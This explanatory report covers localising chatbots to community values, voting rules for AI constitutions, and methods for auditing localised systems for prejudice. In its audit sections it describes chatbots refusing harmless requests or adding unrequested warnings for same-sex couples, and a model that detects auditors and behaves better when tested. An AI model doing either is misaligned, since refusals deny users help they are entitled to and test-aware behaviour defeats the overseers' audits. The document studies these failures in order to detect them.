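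This is encouraging evidence about one public, but not about a hostile one. The researchers invited only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, and they had already imposed their own minimum standard by removing hateful statements.

The public also wanted answers that were "as law abiding as possible", but its constitution does not explain what to do when the law discriminates. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model and acknowledge that people will need to settle them more carefully. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that a constitution needs its own rules about whose principles to include and how to break ties.

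### Counting support within each group

Huang and colleagues did not simply choose the most popular statements. Their software placed people who voted alike in the same group, which produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then scored each statement by group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × …

Each term in the formula is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with statement s. Because the formula multiplies these terms, low support in any group lowers the score, however small that group is. The cut-off score was about 0.723, which gave the public's constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's.

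Suppose 1,000 residents of a town vote on the statement "The AI should discourage weddings between two women". The result depends on how support is spread and how the software groups the voters:

| Groups | Support in each | Overall support | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 200 people | 95% and 20% | 80% | 0.19 | Fails |
| 800 and 200 people | 86% and 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Passes |
| 950 people, and 50 gay residents who all disagree | 93% and 0% | 88% | 0 | Fails |
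| The same voters in two groups of 500, with 25 gay residents in each | 88% and 88% | 88% | 0.77 | Passes |

In the first row, 80 per cent of the town votes for the statement, but it fails because one group rejects it. In the last two rows, the same people cast the same votes. The gay residents can block the statement only if the software puts them in their own group. It might not, because it sorts people by their votes on all subjects, and 50 people have little effect on the overall pattern.

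The rule can also block a principle that would protect the minority. Suppose all 200 members of the smaller group and 60 per cent of the other 800 people agree with the statement "The AI should help same-sex couples as it helps other couples". The statement has 68 per cent support overall but scores only 0.6. In the American study, the researchers started the discussion with 21 statements of their own. One of these, that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", is not among the final principles.

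Group-aware consensus, like the unanimity rule, tends to leave out disputed matters, and the model then falls back on its earlier training. A developer can reduce this problem by setting the floor first and using consensus only for questions above it. The brides' right to equal help would then not depend on winning 60 or 90 per cent of their neighbours' votes.

### Proportional representation

Some voting rules give a minority a share of the result instead of a veto. Suppose 1,000 residents have to choose ten statements to describe local opinion on marriage, and 800 people approve one set of statements while 200 approve another. If the ten statements with the most votes win, the majority can choose all ten. A proportional rule would let the majority choose about eight and the minority about two.

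*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes two versions of this idea for votes in which people approve as many options as they like. Under justified representation, if a group large enough to fill one place (here, 100 people) all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve at least one of the chosen statements. Extended justified representation guarantees more to larger groups. If 200 people all approve the same two statements, at least one of them must approve at least two of the chosen statements.

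*Generative Social Choice* (2025) limits the total length of the statements and proposes that a group should control a share of that length equal to its share of the population. If nine-tenths of people hold an opinion, statements covering it should take up nine-tenths of the space. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) described generative social choice as the only method of its kind that had proven guarantees of representation.

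Proportional rules suit a chatbot that describes what a town thinks. If two of its ten statements supported the brides, they could see that they have supporters. But their opponents would have the other eight statements, and a group of 40 people would not be guaranteed even one. The rules are also little use for deciding a single request, because help with a wedding plan can't be divided in proportion to local opinion.

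### Groups that cannot safely be counted

Anyone applying a rule that protects groups has to know which groups exist, and members of those groups have to be able to vote honestly. Huang and colleagues could not match their sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect participants' privacy and partly to avoid claiming that a few people spoke for their whole group. These are good reasons, but as a result nobody can tell from the study whether Black or gay participants rejected a principle that most others accepted.

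The difficulty is much worse where gay people risk arrest. Few will tell a pollster that they are gay, and some will vote with the majority to avoid suspicion. Survey researchers can partly solve this with a method called randomised response. Each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 53 per cent say yes to "Are you gay?", about 6 per cent of the population is gay, yet no single "yes" exposes anyone.

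This can show that a group exists, but people may still distrust the method, and learning what a small group thinks takes a large sample. A developer cannot treat silence as consent in such places and will have to rely on the floor to protect the group, using evidence from exiles, human-rights organisations and people who have already chosen to speak publicly.

### Telling users what has changed

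Disclosure helps even users who belong to no recognised group. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that make a system leave something out from laws that make it say something false. They expect companies to obey the first kind, such as the European "right to be forgotten", which can require search engines to remove links about a person. A company should read such a law as narrowly as it legally can and tell the user which requirement affected the answer. If the law also forbids that notice, the company should publish a general description of the restrictions it applies in each country.

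A notice of this kind, which OpenAI promises in its own consumer products, gives the user a reason to look elsewhere for the missing information.

Changes of tone are harder to disclose. No law required the chatbot to drop its congratulations to the brides, and the company may not know about the change. For settings based on custom, a company could publish the local instructions in full and let users compare local and global replies.

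### Leaving, appealing and expiry

A user who dislikes the local settings could turn them off. The brides would no longer have to persuade their neighbours, who could keep the local version if they liked it. But local laws would still apply, and pupils or civil servants may have to use the version their school or ministry provides. In a hostile country, a record that somebody opted out could also put them in danger. The company should therefore offer the choice to everyone at the start, ask for no reason and keep no lasting record of it.

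A successful appeal can change the rule for everyone, while leaving helps only the user who leaves. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who interpret rules and apply them to new cases. Judges also give reasons, which guide later decisions. A company could do the same by letting users challenge a local setting, having people outside the local office review it, and publishing the result without the user's name.

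An organised campaign could flood an appeals system, as the Parents Television Council flooded the FCC with complaints. Reviewers can limit the effect by treating a thousand identical appeals as one argument. They should also accept appeals from organisations, so that a gay user does not have to identify themselves.

Local settings also go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of people whose personal assistants learn their values and, in turn, pull them towards the values that they held in the past. When conditions change at a steady speed v, people's values end up behind by:

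lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here w is how fast people learn from their surroundings, α is how strongly the assistant influences them, and λ is how fast it updates its picture of them. In the paper's standard settings, α and λ are both 0.1, which makes the lag twice as long as it would be if the assistant had no influence. If α rises to 0.5, the lag is six times as long as it would be without that influence. If α stays at 0.1 but λ rises to 0.5, it is only 1.2 times as long. When institutions also follow public opinion, the delay slows them too, so the whole society changes more slowly.

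Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should reduce its influence and update its picture of the user faster when the user falls behind changing conditions. They base this on equations and simulations, not on studies of people. Their model concerns personal assistants and assumes that each environment has a best set of values, so keeping up with a town that is turning against gay people would count as successful adaptation. They do acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

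Expiry dates would require a community to review its settings regularly. A restriction based on local custom could lapse after two years unless a new confidential survey and a published justification supported it. A hostile majority could keep renewing the restriction, but it would have to do so openly and with current evidence. The floor of minimum protections should not expire, because a minority needs it most when local opinion is turning against that minority.

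### One question under each safeguard

In a hypothetical country, gay sex is legal but the law bans "promoting" homosexuality, and most people support the ban. A woman asks a chatbot, "What rights do my girlfriend and I have here, and where could we get married?" Lawyers disagree about whether telling them where they could marry would count as promotion.

| Safeguard | What she would see |
|---|---|
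| None | A refusal or a change of subject, with no reason |
| Kazeev and Phan's floor | An accurate account of her rights, and a list of countries if a narrow reading of the law allows it |
| Human-rights floor | The same facts, in the same tone that a man and a woman would get |
| Group-aware consensus | No local rule against answering, if the software recognised gay residents as a group; otherwise perhaps a refusal |
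| Proportional representation | A summary of local opinion that includes people who support her |
| Disclosure | If the list is missing, a notice that the law restricts information about marriage abroad |
| Leaving the local settings | No advice to be discreet, but the same legal notice |
| Appeal | A way to challenge the company's reading of the law, and later a published decision |
| Expiry | The date when the company last reviewed the restriction, and the date when it lapses |

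A company could combine most of these limits. The woman would get a plain account of her rights at home, then either the list of countries or a notice explaining why it was missing. A link would show how the company interprets the law, when that interpretation is due for review and how to appeal. She could turn off comments based on local custom. The floor and the notice would help her most on the day she asked, because a successful appeal might take months and the consensus rule might never have counted her.

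A harsher law might require the chatbot to tell the user that her relationship is harmful. Kazeev and Phan think the chatbot should decline to discuss the subject if the law allows it to. If the law doesn't, the company has to obey or leave the market, and Kazeev and Phan note that companies have done both. A company that leaves avoids lying to the user, but she then has to choose among chatbots from companies that agreed to lie.

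## How could an auditor tell whether a localised AI system has absorbed prejudice?

An auditor can find out whether a localised chatbot keeps to the limits its company set by sending it hundreds of requests about couples like the two brides, sending the same requests about other couples, and comparing the replies. Even if the limits are good, the company may not know whether the chatbot keeps to them, and the brides cannot tell because they see only their own replies.

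### What to write down before testing

The auditor starts by identifying the community that the system serves and listing the minorities within it. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) drew on the 2021 census and on prejudice recorded in policy documents and reports to test for bias in Nepal. These are sensible sources to start with, but a census omits any group its questions don't cover, which often means gay people. Members of minorities should therefore be able to change the list. Mushkani argues that the people a system affects should have a say in its categories and how it is evaluated, not just supply data. For instance, an audit that treats "religious minorities" as one group could miss bad treatment of one sect if the others are treated well.

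The auditor then lists the decisions the company has left to local standards, such as tone, warnings and refusals, and notes whether each takes effect through hidden instructions, training or a filter. For each decision, the auditor should write down which groups ought to get the same answer. Otherwise the company can justify any difference after seeing it.

### Comparing the system with its unlocalised version

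The most useful comparison is between the localised system and the same system before it was adapted. Both versions should get the same requests in the same language, because language alone can change how readily models endorse restrictions on rights. If one version answers in Hindi and the other in English, the auditor cannot tell whether localisation or language caused a difference in their answers.

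The company can also switch off its local adaptations one at a time. If the brides get ordinary help once a filter is off, that filter was causing the problem.

The base system may itself be prejudiced. Models not adapted for India have shown caste bias, so a localised version could match its base exactly and still treat Dalits badly. The auditor should therefore report how each version treats each group, as well as what localisation changed.

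### Swap tests

In a swap test, the auditor gives a system pairs of requests that differ only in the group mentioned, and compares the answers. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a large swap test on three models. They adapted 800 requests from an existing dataset so that each had a blank for the group, then filled the blanks with 41 groups to produce 32,800 prompts. All the requests were harmful, such as one for an essay on why Canadians should not hold important jobs in technology firms.

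On average, the models refused most often when the target was transgender people, Mexicans or Jews, and least often when it was men, women, Taoists or a few Western nationalities. A refusal in this test protects the group, so the models mostly gave more protection to groups that face more hostility, though Taoists got little.

A chatbot can be right to refuse a harmful request about gay people, but refusing to write a guest list for two brides harms them. An auditor should therefore test both harmful and harmless requests and report the results separately. Otherwise, a chatbot that refused every request mentioning gay people could look fair on average.

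Refusals are hard to count. Khorramrouz and Levy separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model did what the user asked but added a disclaimer. A search for stock phrases identified about 72 per cent of all responses as refusals, and language models sorted the rest. Two people labelled 500 replies to check the automatic labels, which agreed closely with theirs. But a reply that cheerfully steers the brides towards a quiet dinner contains no stock phrase of refusal. The auditor should have people check such replies, and should also record whether each couple got congratulations, unrequested warnings or advice to be discreet.

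### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor writes 400 requests for help with a wedding, each in two versions, one about a same-sex couple and one about a different-sex couple. The auditor sends both versions to both systems.

| System | Refusals, same-sex couples | Refusals, other couples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | 72 of 400 (18%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 12 points |
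| Base | 20 of 400 (5%) | 16 of 400 (4%) | 1 point |

The localised system refuses 18% of requests about same-sex couples and 6% of requests about other couples, compared with 5% and 4% for the base system. Localisation has therefore widened the gap by (18 − 6) − (5 − 4) = 11 percentage points. Refusals about same-sex couples rose by 13 points, but 2 of those could reflect a general increase in caution, since refusals about other couples also rose by 2 points.

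The auditor also needs to know how much of the 11 points could be chance. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. If the four sets of replies are independent, each refusal rate p has a variance of p(1 − p)/400, and the variances add up:

standard error = √[(0.18 × 0.82 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 400] ≈ 0.027

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.3 points, either way, so it runs from about 6 to 16 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

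This calculation ignores the pairing. Some requests will draw refusals whoever the couple are, perhaps because they mention fireworks in a dry forest, and comparing the versions of each request removes that source of variation. Count a refusal as 1 and any other reply as 0. For each request, the auditor calculates:

d = (localised, same-sex − localised, other) − (base, same-sex − base, other)

Suppose d is 1 for 48 requests, −1 for 4 and 0 for the other 348. The average is still (48 − 4)/400, or 11 points. But the variance of d is about 0.118, so the standard error falls to √(0.118/400), or about 0.017, and the interval narrows to about 8 to 14 points. Pairing narrows the interval only if the system is more likely to refuse one version of a request when it refuses another.

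The interval can also be too narrow. If the 400 requests consist of 40 situations, each worded in ten ways, they contain less information than 400 separate situations would. Evan Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test. Tripling the standard error here would widen the paired interval to about 1 to 21 points.

A model can also answer the same request differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The auditor can send each request several times and average the results, but must not count the repeats as new requests. In one of Evan Miller's examples, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds. *Statistical Methods for Multiple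 Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models, which suits a company with versions for many countries.

### Checking what the system says the community believes

A swap test can show that a system treats the brides worse, but not whether it has misjudged local opinion. The auditor should therefore also compare the system's estimate of local opposition to same-sex weddings with a confidential survey of residents' own views. Suppose the system estimates that 70 per cent of residents object, while the survey puts the figure at 45 per cent overall, 25 per cent among people under 30 and 70 per cent among those over 60. The system has then mistaken the views of the oldest residents for those of the whole town.

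Small subgroups make this check less precise. If only 50 respondents belong to a religious minority, the margin of error for that group is about 14 percentage points, even with random sampling. The auditor may need to recruit more people from that group.

*PBBQ* (Farsi, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reports a related comparison for Iran. The researchers asked 250 people whether they agreed with various stereotypes and measured how closely eight models' choices matched the answers. The three models tuned for Persian came closest, though two of them only narrowly beat GPT-4o. The closest, Maral, chose almost at random in the study's main test, so its match may have little to do with knowledge of Iranian opinion.

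Whether a close match with survey answers is good or bad also depends on how the system uses those views. A system that accurately reports how many Iranians hold a stereotype is giving correct information, but it is prejudiced if it applies the stereotype to a person it knows nothing about. The survey check therefore cannot replace the swap test.

### Tests written by the people concerned

Auditors often translate an American test into the local language, which can lead them to look for the wrong prejudices. Farsi and colleagues give the example of an American test whose questions suggest that older people are more creative, whereas the usual stereotype in Iran is that young people are. A translation will also miss insults that exist only in the local language.

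Members of each minority should read a sample of replies in their own language, without knowing which system wrote them, and mark anything insulting, condescending or useless. One gay man may find a reply considerate while another reads it as a warning to hide his sexuality. The auditor should report such disagreements instead of averaging their judgments.

Researchers have begun to write tests from local material. *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) does this for Japan, and *IndoBias* (Hanif, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) does it for Indonesia. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) uses Reddit posts collected in four languages and translates only the search terms. *AfriStereo* (2025) covers African stereotypes and lists other resources, including one built with communities in India.

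| Test | Design | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Shiotani and colleagues, Japan | 152 dialogues by native speakers, each with a biased and an unbiased reply to choose from | Nine models chose the unbiased reply 13–33% of the time, against 91% for people |
| Hanif and colleagues, Indonesia | 544 pairs of sentences in four languages, and questions about 336 groups and institutions | Three locally tuned models preferred the stereotype more often than their base models did, by 2 to 6 points |
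| Farsi and colleagues, Iran | 37,742 questions based on stereotypes that Iranians recognised | Persian-tuned models leaned less towards stereotypes than most others when information was missing, but did not do consistently better when the text held the answer |
| Sun, four languages | 12,000 posts about gender, race and religion | Six models' choices were most lopsided in Spanish for gender and in German for race and religion |

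The Japanese scores are low compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would give, partly because the researchers kept only dialogues in which GPT-4o chose the biased reply, and rewrote others up to three times to get that result. The same models mostly scored between 50 and just over 80 per cent on tests adapted from English, but because of this selection, the gap between the results does not measure how much those tests miss. The Japanese results are still informative, because nine other models also chose biased replies in dialogues designed to elicit them from GPT-4o. In one dialogue, a student named Toshiki Sato wants to greet a white exchange student, and the biased reply assumes that the newcomer speaks English.

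The writers needed few revisions to make GPT-4o fail on ethnicity and region within Japan, but more on race and religion. This is plausibly because developers have trained models hardest to avoid the prejudices that English speakers discuss most. The test does not cover sexual orientation, and its writers were native Japanese speakers who did not necessarily belong to the groups concerned.

The Indonesian study comes closest to the audit described here because it compares adapted models with their bases. It concludes that tuning on local languages strengthens stereotypes, and the evidence for this is good in Indonesian itself. On statements about family roles, the model Sailor2 preferred the stereotype 78 per cent of the time, up from 69 per cent for its base. In Makasar, a smaller language, the figure rose from 35 to 43 per cent. The study counts this as more bias too, but 50 per cent would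 mean no preference, so the model had moved closer to neutral. The smallest average rise, 2 points, could also be due to chance.

Sun's scores also need careful interpretation because they measure how consistently a model picks one side. A model that always rejected the stereotype would score as badly as one that always chose it. The scores still show why auditors should not rely on averages. Spanish and German had almost the same overall score, but the models' choices were more lopsided on gender in one language and on race and religion in the other.

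### When groups should get different answers

An auditor who counts every difference between answers as prejudice will penalise some accurate advice. For example, if two women live where the law does not recognise their marriage, a chatbot misleads them if it tells them that it has the same legal effects as a marriage between a man and a woman.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 fairness tests for language models rewarded treating all groups alike. They wrote eight new tests in which only half the questions call for distinguishing between groups. One question is whom a synagogue may consider when hiring a director to plan its policies. American law lets it consider only Reform Jews, though most employers may not choose staff by religion.

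An auditor can score a model on the share of needed distinctions it makes, and on the share of the distinctions it makes that are right. Suppose that 100 questions call for a distinction and 100 do not. A model that correctly makes a distinction in 80 of the questions that call for one, and wrongly makes one in 20 of those that do not, scores 80 per cent on both measures. A model that treats everyone alike would pass a simple swap test but score zero on the first measure.

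Two of the ten models in the study did almost perfectly on older fairness tests but seldom scored above 75 per cent on the new ones. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising real differences. A company that responds to a bad audit by adding such an instruction could therefore make its system's legal advice less accurate. Half of the new tests are specific to the United States, so auditors elsewhere would have to write their own.

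A test of legal knowledge does not show whether the law is just. If a country bans "promoting" homosexuality, the auditor should record which refusals the law requires and which go further. To separate them, the auditor can repeat the 400 requests with users who live in Lisbon and will marry there, while keeping the local settings on. If the 11-point gap disappears, the system was probably responding to the law or to conditions in the country. If the gap remains, the law is a poor explanation for it. The company's minimum protections should determine whether it obeys an unjust law.

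Other differences depend on facts about a group. In the Indonesian study, the model Qwen3-8B described the Korowai and the Bajau, two small ethnic groups, as worse off than the Javanese. Hanif and colleagues treat this as bias but note that it may reflect real disparities. A chatbot would be right to mention poverty in a report on Korowai villages, but not to assume that a Korowai job applicant is homeless or, as one model did, to label the group "lawless".

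### Minorities too small or too endangered to survey

Many tests exclude small groups by design. Hanif and colleagues kept a pair of sentences only if at least three of five Indonesians recognised the stereotype, so a pair about a group that few people have heard of could not qualify. They added the questions about 336 groups and institutions partly for this reason.

A swap test uses invented requests, so an auditor can run it without finding any members of the group. This makes it the safest check in a country where gay people risk arrest. The auditor should run it from abroad, so that nobody in the country has a record of such requests on their account. The company would therefore have to make the local version available outside the country.

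Judging the replies still requires people who know the group. Emigrants and organisations outside the country can help, though they may not know the latest slang. With only five or ten judges, percentages mean little, so the auditor should publish the judges' objections instead. One well-explained report that a common phrase is a slur is reason enough to investigate.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

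A model that does well in an audit may still show prejudice in ordinary use. The company might have trained it on a published test, or the model might respond to signs that a request comes from an auditor, such as neat wording and a list of options. Sun also notes that a model's forced choices may not predict how it behaves in longer replies.

Auditors can make a test harder to spot by keeping the requests unpublished, copying the way real users write and mixing in unrelated questions. They can also ask the company for refusal rates from real conversations. If the localised system refuses 6 per cent of requests about same-sex weddings in the audit but 18 per cent in daily use, the audit may have missed something, or real users may ask harder questions, so the auditor should compare similar requests. None of these steps can prove that a system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

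### Who could run the audit

What an auditor can learn depends on what the company provides:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| An ordinary account | Run swap tests on the local version, and on the global one if it is available |
| The base system and the local instructions | Measure what localisation changed, and repeat requests many times |
| Filters, training data, guidance for raters and refusal records | Find the cause of a gap, and compare the test with daily use |

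The worked example needs only 1,600 replies, so a university group or a charity could afford it. The company's own staff have the best access, but they also have a reason to prefer favourable results. A national regulator may have legal powers, but it is a poor choice if the government ordered the local version and shares the prejudice. It would be better for minority organisations to choose the groups and judge the replies, while independent researchers run the tests with access provided by the company.

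The law does not yet require much of this. The European Union's AI Act will make developers of "high-risk" systems examine their data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination. The Act lists hiring, education and decisions about public benefits among its high-risk uses, but a wedding-planning chatbot probably falls outside the list. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed parts of the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports a vote of 423 to 57 for the changes.

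Developers who follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready, and it covers quality management. An auditor who finds an 11-point gap therefore has no finished set of standards to judge it against.

OpenAI's promises about its consumer products are easier to check. If the localised system in the example were one of those products, an auditor could count how many of its 72 refusals came with a notice that the law required the refusal. But a promise to notify users doesn't give outsiders the right to see the base system or the local instructions. A company that adapts a model for a government could include that right in the contract before it hands over the system.
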